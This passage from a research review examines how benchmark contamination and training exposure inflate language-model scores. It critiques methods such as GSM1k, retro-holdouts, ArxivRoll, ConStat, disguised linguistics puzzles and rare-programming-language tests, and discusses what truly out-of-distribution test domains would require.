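Leaked items are probably not the only cause of the gaps. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of the GSM8K test tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One maths model built on Mistral 7B had a gap of 7.2 points although it gave that text a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a reward model based on synthetic solutions, which may have taught it how to solve GSM8K problems without showing it the problems. The Llemma models had almost no gap, even though their training data contained a few GSM8K problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also collect training data that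 resembles a benchmark, or choose the version of a model that scores best on it.

GSM1k cannot measure what models gain from practice on similar problems, because it deliberately keeps GSM8K's domain and task. Its writers worked from GSM8K examples and matched them so well that people could barely tell the difference. In Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment with murder mysteries, accuracy rose almost equally on seen and unseen items, so comparing the two would have missed nearly the whole effect. Similarly, GPT-4o's gap of 0.2 points between GSM8K and GSM1k makes it unlikely that the model gained much from particular GSM8K problems, but it may have gained a lot from thousands of others like them.

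### Rebuilding a hold-out set after release

Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, propose a formal standard for such imitations. Since few builders set aside a random part of a benchmark before release, Haimes and colleagues write a substitute later, which they call a retro-holdout. It has to pass four tests:

1. Models trained before the benchmark's release must score about equally well on both sets.
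2. A BERT classifier trained to tell the two sets apart must do no better than chance.
3. The items in each set must be about equally similar to one another in meaning, as measured by embeddings.
4. People who see two old items and one new one must be unable to pick out the new one.

The set passes if none of the tests finds a difference at the 5% significance level.

They applied the method to TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common false beliefs. They couldn't imitate the questions that its builders had selected as most misleading using a version of GPT-3, because that version is no longer available. The new set imitates the other questions in one category, misconceptions. Some of the 20 models they tested scored as much as 16 points higher on the original questions than on the new ones. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B.

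GPT-4 scored 1.2 points higher on GSM1k's new problems than on the old ones. The kind of question may explain the contrast with TruthfulQA. Seeing the answers in advance should help more there, because a good model can solve an arithmetic problem it has never seen but can't work out whether a popular belief about history is true.

Haimes and colleagues go too far in concluding that developers' use of the benchmark, deliberate or not, must explain any significant gap. Failing to find a difference between two sets does not prove that they are equally hard, and the models available for the difficulty test were weak, with margins of error above 7 points for two of the three. If TruthfulQA's builders had already used the most famous misconceptions, the new set would contain more obscure ones. Weak models might do badly on both sets, while GPT-4 would have learned about the famous misconceptions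 from ordinary training text. Part of the gap would then reflect how often people discuss each belief online.

Haimes and colleagues also vouch for the new set only when testing models whose training data ends before January 2024, because parts of it appeared online that month. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, so it may also be in the training data of models trained since then.

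### Datasets newer than the model

Testing a model on datasets published after its training data was collected takes less work than writing an imitation of an existing dataset. Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, did this with 12 models, from the original GPT-3 to GPT-3.5-turbo and LLaMA, and 16 classification datasets, with SST-2 among the older ones. They checked whether each model beat the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common label.

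Li and Flanigan found that models beat the baseline much more often on datasets older than the models' training data. They also prompted the models to produce training examples for each task. In 51 pairs of a model and a newer dataset, the model produced none, and it beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of those pairs.

The newer datasets differ from the older ones in more than their dates, so this result does not necessarily mean that these models could do almost no classification task they had not practised. The newer datasets include statements from legal wills, texts about central-bank policy and metaphors in headlines, so the comparison combines new items with new domains and new tasks. In the three-row table, it goes from the first row to the third or beyond. To check difficulty, Li and Flanigan showed that fine-tuned models did about equally well on old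 and new datasets. But a fine-tuned model learns a dataset's labelling rule from thousands of examples, while a prompted model has to infer it from a few examples or none. The open models also scored close to the baseline on the older datasets, so we can learn little from their failure on the newer ones.

The comparison between successive versions of GPT-3 is more convincing. From text-davinci-001 to text-davinci-002, average accuracy rose on datasets from before 2021 and fell on later ones. A general improvement should have raised both. Li and Flanigan infer that the additional instruction training was specific to certain older datasets, which this report calls task exposure.

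Their search of instruction data gave mixed results. Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on instructions, had 8 examples of the SST-2 task in its instruction data and scored 14.6 points higher than LLaMA on SST-2. But it gained 24.2 points on CREPE, a dataset for which the search found no examples.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, also relied on dates. Since ChatGPT's training data reportedly ran to 2021, they chose two datasets released in 2022, the Flipkart product reviews and the DDXPlus medical cases. They acknowledge that ChatGPT may have trained on similar reviews and cases, and suggest thinking of these datasets as "out-of-example". They still consider them useful for OOD evaluation because language changes over time, though product reviews probably change very little in a year or two.

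The results are hard to interpret for the same reason. On Flipkart, ChatGPT's F1 score was 60.6, the same as DeBERTa-L's, a model with 435 million parameters. On DDXPlus, ChatGPT scored 20.2, compared with 4.0 for random guessing. Neither result shows how much text about products or medical symptoms ChatGPT had been trained on.

A date split also stops working as soon as developers collect new training data. In December 2024, Yang, Tab and colleagues still treated Flipkart and DDXPlus as out-of-distribution for newer models, about two years after the datasets' release. Items can leak even before publication. Researchers had tried a dataset about central-bank policy on GPT-3 models before releasing it, and Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI then trained on those queries. Zhang and colleagues also had to send GSM1k to commercial models, so they held back a few problems to check for leaks later.

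### A benchmark that renews itself

A new test can end up in the training data the next time developers collect it, so one solution is to keep making new tests. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ArxivRoll, which generates a new test every six months from recent arXiv preprints. A program turns passages into multiple-choice questions in which the model has to put shuffled sentences in order, fill gaps with the right sentences, or choose the passage that comes next. The team publishes and retires each test after one round of evaluation.

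ArxivRoll reports two numbers for each model. The first is meant to reveal leaked benchmarks. For one pair of tests from the same field, it is

2 · (public score − private score) / (public score + private score)

The second is the spread of a model's scores across eight fields, such as physics and economics. Liang and colleagues take a large spread as a sign that developers trained the model for the fields that benchmarks cover and neglected the others.

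Neither number separates the two causes well. The public and private tests differ in task and difficulty as well as in age. A model that scores 75% on an established exam and 25%, the chance level, on ordering sentences gets a value of 1. It would get the same value if it had never seen the exam but the ordering task was too hard for it. The published values for the spread lie between 0.22 and 1.30 points, but the standard error of an open model's score in one field is often about 1 point, so much of the spread could be noise. The spread also cannot reveal overtraining on a type of task, because the same three tasks appear in every field.

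On ordering sentences in computer science papers, Qwen3-8B scored 31.0%, the larger Qwen3-14B 4.7% and Phi-4-Reasoning 2.0%. Guessing would score 25%, so the two lowest scores suggest that those models did not give their answers in the expected form. The evaluation cut answers off at 50 tokens, and a model that reasons before answering would often reach that limit before giving its answer.

The results for commercial models from 2025 are more plausible but imprecise, with standard errors of about 7 points per field. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 35% to 60% on ordering sentences, depending on the field, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 31% to 58%. Both models have plenty of room to improve, but these results don't show that their scores on public benchmarks were inflated.

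New research papers also belong to a familiar domain, since most large corpora contain earlier ones, though not always in the same format. ArxivRoll's questions include raw LaTeX code, and Magnusson and colleagues found that a model trained on C4 could barely predict such code. A low score on ArxivRoll could therefore reflect an unfamiliar format as easily as new content.

### Rewriting old items

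In principle, rewriting a test keeps its subject and difficulty closer to the original. For maths, a program can store a problem as a template and insert new numbers each time. Zhang and colleagues cite Srivastava and colleagues (2024), who did this and inferred that models were heavily overfitted to the MATH benchmark. GSM-Symbolic also uses templates. However, Zhang and colleagues note that templates produce only small variations on existing problems.

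New numbers can also make a problem harder. Language models make more mistakes with larger numbers, which is why Zhang and colleagues matched the size of the answers in GSM1k. Difficulty is an even bigger confound in counterfactual tasks, which change a rule of the task. A model that adds well in base ten and badly in base nine may have memorised sums, but most people are also slower and less accurate in base nine. One way to control for difficulty is to keep the numbers the same size and compare models, since extra difficulty should affect all of them while exposure to the original problems should affect only some. This works less well for changed rules, because nearly every model was trained on far more base-ten than base-nine arithmetic.

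*CoreEval* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses recent news to rewrite five classification datasets. A language model extracts the people, places and relations in a sentence, and a database of world events supplies current facts about them. The model then writes a new sentence using these facts and keeping the original label, and checks whether the label still fits. The tasks include recognising emotions, irony and attitudes to a topic, which are closer to classifying the sentiment of film reviews than school maths is.

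Without examples in the prompt, three commercial models did 5.42% worse on average on the updated datasets, and eight open models did 3.62% worse. The drops were largest for emotions and attitudes. Zhao and colleagues say the models may have seen the original items, or the news may have changed how people express feelings and opinions. They also suggest that the commercial models' larger drops may reflect heavier contamination.

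Wrong labels could explain much of this. When people checked a sample of the updated items, they judged between 94% and 97% of them accurate, depending on the dataset. If a share e of the labels in a two-label test is wrong, and a model's true accuracy is a, its measured accuracy falls by

e · (2a − 1)

With 5% wrong labels, a model that is right 80% of the time loses 3 points and one that is right 70% of the time loses 2. Errors at this rate would account for a large part of the average loss. They would also lower the commercial models' scores more, because those models mostly started with higher scores. The original datasets presumably contain errors too, so the true effect is probably smaller.

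### Contamination as performance that does not generalise

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) proposes defining contamination as inflated benchmark performance that does not generalise, whatever its cause, instead of as exposure to test items. By this definition, a model that has seen every test item but does just as well on new ones is not contaminated. A model can also be contaminated without having seen any test item, for example if its developers chose it from many candidates because of its score.

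To measure this, they compare a benchmark with a similar reference test, and use a set of other models to correct for difficulty:

contamination = actual benchmark score − H(score on the reference test)

The function H matches ranks, so if a model's score on the reference test is at the median of the other models, H predicts a median benchmark score too. In an illustration by Dekoninck and colleagues, a model scores 60% on the reference test, from which H predicts 37% on a harder benchmark. The model actually scores 72% on that benchmark, so the estimated contamination is 35 points.

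ConStat's method is close to effective robustness in reverse. It predicts a model's score on the familiar test from its score on a fresh one, and counts any excess over that prediction as inflation rather than robustness.

The meaning of the result depends on the reference test:

- **Reworded items** reveal a model that has memorised only the exact wording.
- **New items of the same kind** reveal a model whose gains are limited to the old items.
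- **A different benchmark for the same skill** reveals gains that do not carry over to other tests of that skill. This is closest to what Spiesberger and colleagues call shallow generalisation.

In a controlled trial with fine-tuned models, ConStat used new items as the reference and detected 98.4% of the models that had trained on test items or reworded copies of them. Its estimates closely followed the true size of the effect.

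Dekoninck and colleagues then tested models whose training data they did not know. None of their reference models failed on reworded items, so exact wording seems to matter little. Using new items, they found that scores were inflated by 6.6 points for Llama 3 70B on the science test ARC and by 3.4 points for Llama 2 70B on HellaSwag. For three small models at the top of a public leaderboard, the inflation on GSM8K was about 9 points. They suspect that selecting the top models from thousands of entries contributed, in which case scores could be inflated without a leak.

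The estimates depend on how the new items are made. For Mistral 7B, ConStat gives 8.3 points of contamination on GSM8K, but the gap between GSM8K and GSM1k is 2.7 points. Both teams measured an accuracy of about 39% on GSM8K, so the difference comes from the new items and the correction for difficulty. Zhang and colleagues paid people to write their problems, while Dekoninck and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo. Dekoninck and colleagues object that small differences between GSM8K and GSM1k may explain some of the gaps in the GSM1k study. Their own synthetic items could also differ from GSM8K, though their correction removes any difference that affects all models equally.

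Comparisons with a different benchmark are even harder to interpret. Phi-2 scored 36 points higher on GSM8K than its result on MathQA, another maths test, would predict. Dekoninck and colleagues think the gap arose because models could write out their steps on GSM8K but had to choose an answer immediately on MathQA.

The correction also limits what ConStat can show about coverage. ConStat compares a model only with other models, nearly all of which were trained on web text. If every model does well on sentences about films because all of them were trained on film reviews, ConStat will detect no contamination.

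### Have the gaps shrunk?

For school maths, the gap had almost disappeared among the strongest models by mid-2024. Size and overall ability seem to matter more than release date. Llama 2 70B had a gap of 0.8 points, while the newer but much smaller Llama 3 8B had a gap of 5.4. Liang and colleagues find the opposite trend in some series, such as Phi, where inflation appears to grow as the models improve, but flaws in their measure make this doubtful. None of the comparisons in this section includes a model from 2026. The small gaps on GSM8K also don't show that gaps are small on harder tests, where models have more to gain from seeing the items.

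### Publishing a test that models cannot learn from

Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, object that private tests are hard for outsiders to verify and that constantly changing tests make progress hard to track. They propose publishing a fixed benchmark in a form that models can answer but not learn from.

When a transformer, the usual type of language model, reads a prompt, each layer stores two lists of numbers for every token, called keys and values, which the model uses to write its answer. Al-Lawati and colleagues would publish these lists, along with one other internal state, in place of the question, and leave the correct answers in plain text. Because each model represents text differently, the benchmark's builders would encode the questions with a widely used "anchor" model, and evaluators would translate the numbers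 for the model they want to test.

They require that recovering the question be impractical, that a model answer the encoded question about as well as the original, and that the translation work for other models. The first requirement looks difficult to meet. In a standard transformer, the first layer's keys and values for a token depend only on that token and its position. Anyone with the anchor model's weights could compare these keys and values with those of every token in the model's vocabulary and so reconstruct the question. The translation could also add errors that differ from model to model, which would make comparisons unfair in a new way.

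Even a perfect version would prevent only item exposure, and only for text that is not already public, which rules out the sentences in SST-2. It could protect newly written film sentences, but the models would still have been trained on other reviews and on the task. To remove domain exposure, the builders would have to choose a different subject.

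## What a new target domain would have to look like

A new subject alone would not be enough, because the web covers most subjects a benchmark builder is likely to think of. Suppose a railway tunnel's maintenance crew writes short notes about the state of the lining, and a model has to classify each note as good or bad news. The task resembles judging film reviews, but the web probably contains very little text like these notes. Even so, they would be a fair test of transfer only if they met several other conditions.

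### Five requirements

1. **The training data contains no copies or semantic duplicates of the test items.** Otherwise a right answer may come from memory. A search for shared word sequences can't establish this, since standard filters missed most of the semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data.
2. **The training data contains little other text of the same kind.** Newly written items alone don't ensure this. Nobody can prove that a web corpus contains no tunnel notes at all, so the builders should estimate how many there are.
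3. **The model can learn the rule from what the tester provides.** In a tunnel, "ring 40 weeping again" means that water is seeping through the lining, whereas a film that leaves its audience weeping may be a good one. Without a glossary or labelled examples, a model could fail on this note because it lacks a single fact.
4. **People can do the task.** Tunnel engineers should agree on the labels, which would show that the labels make sense. People who know nothing about tunnels should also do reasonably well with the same glossary and examples as the model, which would show that those materials are sufficient.
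5. **There is a familiar control of equal difficulty.** A score of 80% on tunnel notes means little without a score on notes from a domain the model knows, with texts as short and labels as clear.

*SynthWorlds* offers a way to build such a control for questions about facts. It pairs two collections of text whose facts connect in exactly the same way. One describes the real world and the other an invented world, where knowledge of the real one is useless. If a model scores higher on the real-world collection, stored knowledge is the likely reason. A control for tunnel notes would be harder to build, because changing the names in a film review does not turn it into a tunnel note.

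### Why the domain must share something with the training data

A test that had nothing in common with anything the model has read would measure nothing. In an invented language where every sentence is a row of ten symbols, each one of two kinds, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sentences. The test's builders label each sentence positive or negative and show the model 20 of them with their labels. The other 1,004 labels could be anything, and exactly half of the labellings that fit the 20 examples make any given new sentence positive. Averaged over all these labellings, every model scores 50% on the new sentences, whatever its training.

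A model can do better only by assuming something about the rule, for example that simple rules are more likely than complicated ones. That assumption has to come from its design or from earlier training. This is why Yu and colleagues remark that an OOD test can differ from the training data only partly. The tunnel notes keep English and the difference between good and bad news but change the subject and much of the vocabulary. If the builders state what they kept and what they changed, readers can tell what a high score means.

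The amount of overlap matters too. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026), a test of rare programming languages, cites an experiment in which worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy on Pyth, a language derived from Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%. In its own test on five languages that look nothing like Python, three solved examples raised the average by only 0.8 points.

### Measuring the distance from a corpus

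The crudest way to estimate how far a domain is from a corpus is to count the word sequences they share. Reworded text looks new by this measure, and tunnel notes could look new just because the crew abbreviates and misspells.

Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, compare embeddings instead. They define the novelty of a text y, relative to a corpus C, as its distance from the closest document d:

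novelty(y) = min over d in C of [1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d))]

Here φ turns a text into an embedding, and the cosine is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction. They applied this to text written by SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public training data. They cut the whole pretraining corpus into 512-token pieces and fetched the 100 closest to each text. A second, more precise model then compared stretches of 50 to 500 tokens. Finally, they divided the similarity by the median for human-written text from outside the corpus. A result of 1 means a text is about as close to the corpus as new human writing usually is, and a higher result means it is less novel.

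The division corrects for distortions in the search, such as a preference for short documents, but a benchmark builder would have to divide by a different figure. Davydov and colleagues chose human texts to match the domain of the model's output, so any distance between that whole domain and the corpus cancels out. To measure that distance, the builder would divide by the figure for a familiar domain. If tunnel notes had a median similarity of 0.45 and new film reviews had one of 0.75, the ratio would be 0.6.

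Text can be far from the pretraining data simply because it is nonsense, so distance alone does not make a good target domain. Davydov and colleagues therefore kept only correct answers when they studied question answering, though the filter is imperfect. One answer they counted as correct warns that swallowed gum can block the digestive system, while the reference answer says that gum passes through. The accepted answer has a similarity score of only 0.51, so it looks quite novel.

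A given similarity score is also hard to interpret. In their search of Olmo 3's training data, Spiesberger and colleagues found that 60% to 85% of the pairs with a cosine above 0.8 were duplicates, while almost none were at the low end of the range they examined. For the MuSR murder mysteries, the closest match had a cosine of about 0.4. They searched only 1% of the pretraining data, so this is limited evidence that MuSR meets the requirement about copies. A low score also doesn't mean that the model has never read detective stories. Finally, these numbers apply to one embedding model, which learned from existing text and may place text in an unfamiliar language or notation almost anywhere in its embedding space.

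A third approach looks for signs of unfamiliarity inside the model. *At the Edge of Understanding* uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to describe a language model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. If the input is unusual, the autoencoder should need more features, or rarer ones, and still reproduce the activations less accurately. The paper combines these signs in an "energy score":

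F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ zᵢ · ln((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

where x is the activation, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, s is the median reconstruction error in training, zᵢ is the strength of feature i, and pᵢ is the share of training examples that activate the feature. A feature that is active in half of the training examples adds nothing. One that is active in 1% of them adds 4.6 times its strength.

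The controlled test used the small model trained on TinyStories, a model that had seen almost no typing errors. Its sixth layer activated nearly 30% more features when every word contained an error than it did on clean text. The average energy score rose from 527.9 to 568.7 when half of the words contained errors. The measure therefore detects a known shift, at least on average. But when only a fifth of the words contained errors, the scores overlapped a lot with those of clean text, so a single score is of little use for detecting a mild shift.

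The meaning is less clear for a web-scale model. The paper also examined Llama 3.1 8B, using an autoencoder trained on chat conversations, so an unusual input is one that differs from those chats, not necessarily from Llama's pretraining corpus. The energy score was also almost uncorrelated with two established measures of unusual inputs (absolute correlations below 0.09), so the three can't all measure the same distance.

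Accuracy is no better as a sign of distance. On MMLU, errors in 5% of the words lowered Llama's score from 66.7% to 51.0% and GPT-4o mini's from 82.1% to 74.9%, although the web is full of typing errors and the models' training data surely contained many. Oddly, raising the error rate from 5% to 75% lowered GPT-4o mini's score by only another 6 points. The drops were similar but somewhat smaller on a version of MMLU built to avoid contamination, which suggests that part of the loss on the original came from disturbing memorised questions.

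### Translating a language from one grammar book

Kalamang is a language of western New Guinea that linguists have only recently documented. *Machine Translation from One Book* (Tanzer et al., 2023) tests whether a model with no training in Kalamang can translate sentences into and out of the language when given a 500-page grammar book in its prompt. The test seems to meet the requirement about similar text unusually well, and the book supplies rules as well as examples.

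Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, separated the book's translated examples from its explanations and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored the translations with chrF++, which measures character and word overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Material in the prompt | Length in tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
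|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more translated sentences | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the examples. Adding the explanations made no difference to translation into English. It raised the score for translation from English by 3.6 points, but this gain shrank to 0.7 when Aycock and colleagues tidied the examples and included their word-by-word glosses. Across all the prompts they tried, the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt predicted the score well. They conclude that the explanations gave no significant advantage beyond the extra words in them.

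So the test measures a narrower kind of transfer than its name suggests. Gemini could use unfamiliar words once it had seen them translated, and combine them with its command of English. There is no evidence that it could learn a grammatical rule from a description and apply it in translation. A 1.3-billion-parameter translation model fine-tuned on the book's sentences did about as well as Gemini when translating into Kalamang, scoring 34.2 points.

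The human comparison is weak. According to Aycock and colleagues, the original test had only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction, and the human translator may have learned from the test items along the way. The grammar book is also written for linguists, not learners, so a model's failure to learn from it may be due to the book. As a control, Aycock and colleagues repeated the experiment with Nepali, which was in Gemini's training data. Gemini scored 42.5 from English into Nepali without help and 42.6 with a whole grammar book. This fits the view that exposure in training makes such material redundant, but the Nepali sentences come from a different test, so the two languages are not matched for difficulty.

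Kalamang may not stay unfamiliar either, because a dictionary with thousands of its words and sentences is online. Al-Lawati and colleagues mention the Kalamang test as an example of a benchmark with restricted access that could still reach training data indirectly.

### Disguised linguistics puzzles

A better-controlled candidate makes familiar material unfamiliar. In a linguistics olympiad, students get sentences in a language they don't know, with translations, and have to work out enough of the grammar to translate more. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) takes 82 such problems from the British competition and replaces the letters of the foreign language, in up to six different ways for each problem. Knowing Finnish or Welsh then doesn't help a model, but the problems still require the same reasoning.

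The replacement has to preserve the grammar. The Turkish suffix meaning "without" is -siz after e or i, -suz after o or u, -süz after ö or ü, and -sız after a or ı. A replacement that split up these vowel pairs at random would hide the pattern that the student is supposed to find. Experts therefore wrote rules for each problem by hand, and two medallists from the international olympiad checked a sample.

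The best models solved about 59% of the original questions, and none solved more than 48% of the disguised ones. GPT-5, which scored the 48%, came out in August 2025, so newer models may well do better.

Three checks help to explain the drop:

- **Questions without their context.** When the experimenters removed the information needed to solve the problems, GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original questions but only 2% of the disguised ones. It had simply translated some Welsh sentences.
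- **Unpublished problems.** On five problems from the 2025 competition that were not yet online, disguise caused a similar drop. The models could not have memorised those problems, so the loss must have another cause.
- **Widely spoken languages.** The drop was especially large for Japanese, Finnish and Italian. At the two hardest levels, it grew with the number of people who speak the language.

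Together, these results point to domain exposure. The models had been trained on text in these languages, even if not on the problems themselves, and disguising the languages removed that advantage. New problems alone would not have revealed this effect, because a model trained on Italian text still has an advantage on a new, undisguised puzzle about Italian.

Strange letter sequences may also be harder in themselves, for people as well as models. Khouja and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning 172 people to an original or a disguised problem. On six fairly easy problems, disguise lowered people's scores by 5.7 points and the models' average by 8.6, which leaves about 3 points to attribute to the models' prior knowledge. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, dropped 5.8 points, almost the same as people. With fewer than 100 people in each group,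 the human figure could easily be wrong by several points, and the six problems are too easy to represent the whole test. But it would be a mistake to attribute all of the best models' 11-point drop to lost knowledge.

The evidence that people can solve the harder problems is indirect. In *Think Fast* (2026), four olympiad medallists estimated how long the problems should take, from 8 minutes at the easiest level to 75 at the hardest. So specialists can solve the problems, but nobody has reported how often ordinary participants solve the disguised versions of the hardest ones.

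Of the candidates here, this one comes closest to meeting all five requirements. It doesn't remove task exposure, since past olympiad problems and their solutions are online, but that exposure is the same for the original and disguised versions.

### Rare programming languages

Sharma and Chopra looked for unfamiliar text in code, using five rare programming languages. Brainfuck has eight commands that move along a row of memory cells and change them. Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Befunge-98 programs run in two dimensions across a grid, Shakespeare programs read like the dialogue of a play, and Unlambda builds everything from a few basic functions. The benchmark has 80 programming problems, which the best models solve every time in Python or JavaScript. In the rare languages, with documentation in the prompt, the best result under any prompting method was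 11.2%.

They infer that the models were working outside their pretraining distribution. To show how scarce the test languages are, they count the GitHub repositories tagged with each language's name. Python, by comparison, has 684,596. They add that the test languages have almost no commercial use, so developers have no economic reason to train models on them.

*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), a follow-up three months later, tested models as agents on the same problems and got different results. The agents could edit files, run programs any number of times, and submit each solution up to three times. They also worked through all 80 problems in one session, so they could reuse earlier work. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

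| Language | GitHub repositories | GPT-5.4, one attempt | GPT-5.4, up to five corrections | GPT-5.4 as an agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 98.8 | 15.0 |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 2.5 | 11.2 | 100 | 80.0 |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 100 | 70.0 |

GPT-5.4's training data was presumably the same in each column, so lack of exposure can't fully explain its low scores in the first two. Scarcity doesn't predict difficulty well either. Sonnet did worst by far on Brainfuck, the most common of the four languages, and solved every Whitespace problem. Sharma and Chopra had attributed the complete failure on Whitespace to its rarity, after ruling out some technical explanations, but most of the agents solved over 80% of those problems.

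The strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck or Befunge code, instead of writing in these rare languages directly. Sharma and colleagues call this strategy metaprogramming. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck directly and failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed every test. JavaScript and Rust worked nearly as well as Python.

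These agents succeeded partly by turning an unfamiliar problem into one about Python, which they already knew. When the experimenters banned generators, Opus's Brainfuck score fell from 64 problems to 27, and GPT-5.4's from 79 to 29. But the generators still had to produce correct Brainfuck, and 29 problems is far more than the 5 that GPT-5.4 had solved with five corrections. Being able to run and test code evidently helped a great deal even without Python. Anyone who claims that a domain is out of reach for a model should therefore state which tools the model had.

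Written advice about the strategy hardly helped weaker agents. On Brainfuck, Sonnet solved 12 problems with or without it. Sonnet solved 64 when given a library of helper code that contained no solutions. Similarly, in the Kalamang experiment, Gemini gained much more from examples it could use directly than from explanations.

The languages only partly meet the requirement about similar text, since 2,028 repositories may hold a fair amount of Brainfuck. A bigger problem is that the Python version is not a fair control. It is easier, because the inventors of the rare languages made them awkward on purpose. Programmers who know Python would also do much worse in Brainfuck at first, and neither study's main comparison includes them. The effect of unfamiliarity is therefore at most the 89-point gap between Python and the best rare-language score, and probably much smaller.

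Still, the test separates models that score similarly on familiar benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real problems from public Python projects, GPT-5.4 scored 78.2% and Kimi K2.5 scored 76.8%. On the four rare languages, GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% and Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3%. The two models ran in different software, which may explain some of the gap, but similar scores on familiar code don't imply similar ability to adapt.

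### Private records

The tunnel notes are one example of text that an organisation has never published. Other candidates include ward notes, complaint letters and repair logs. Copies are unlikely to be in a web corpus, and the organisation already employs specialists who can check the labels. It is harder to find private text that doesn't resemble anything on the web. Published case reports resemble ward notes, and forums are full of complaints, so pretraining data may already cover the domain even though the items are new.

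Outsiders also can't check results on private records, as with other private tests. An organisation could partly solve this by testing an open model on its own computers, searching that model's public training corpus for text similar to the records, and publishing the similarity scores without the records. It couldn't do this for a commercial model whose training data is secret.

### A test outside text

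ARC-AGI-3 is a non-text benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation designed for novelty. It consists of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve the games, but frontier AI models scored below 1% when it was released in March 2026. A much higher score later would not by itself show how well models cope with novelty, because developers who know the format can make similar games for practice and, as with Brainfuck, the tools around a model may account for part of the gain.

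### Can training cover everything?

Perhaps novelty matters little in practice. Most people ask language models for common things, and developers can collect or generate examples of each. If every common task is in the training data, nearly every request is in-distribution, and users won't notice whether the model can handle text unlike anything it has read. Several results above support this, since they suggest that developers can often close a gap with little effort once a benchmark exposes it. Training on 125 murder mysteries with solutions raised Olmo 3's accuracy on new ones by about 20 points, and a small code library was enough to make Sonnet good at Brainfuck.

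Aycock and colleagues give similar advice for rare languages, recommending collecting translated sentences instead of hoping that models will learn from grammar books. But someone has to collect those sentences, and thousands of languages have no more material than Kalamang, which has more than 3,000 translated sentences.

Rare requests can also cause a large share of the failures. Suppose 90% of requests are common, and a model handles 95% of the common requests and half of the rare ones correctly. Out of every 100 requests, the common ones produce 4.5 failures and the rare ones produce 5. Even if better coverage of the common tasks eliminated all of their failures, more than half of the total would remain.

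Developers can't get data for some of those rare tasks. Sharma and colleagues give the examples of companies' internal programming languages, proprietary configuration files and local conventions for using tools, none of which appear in public corpora. Other tasks don't exist yet when training ends. Developers may also have no commercial reason to collect data that they could get, as Sharma and Chopra argue is the case for Brainfuck, although a well-known benchmark gives them another reason to collect it.

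Training on a task also makes it a poor test of transfer. If a developer adds thousands of tunnel notes to the training data, the model will probably read tunnel notes well, but its score on them will be very weak evidence of how it would read the first notes from a dam.
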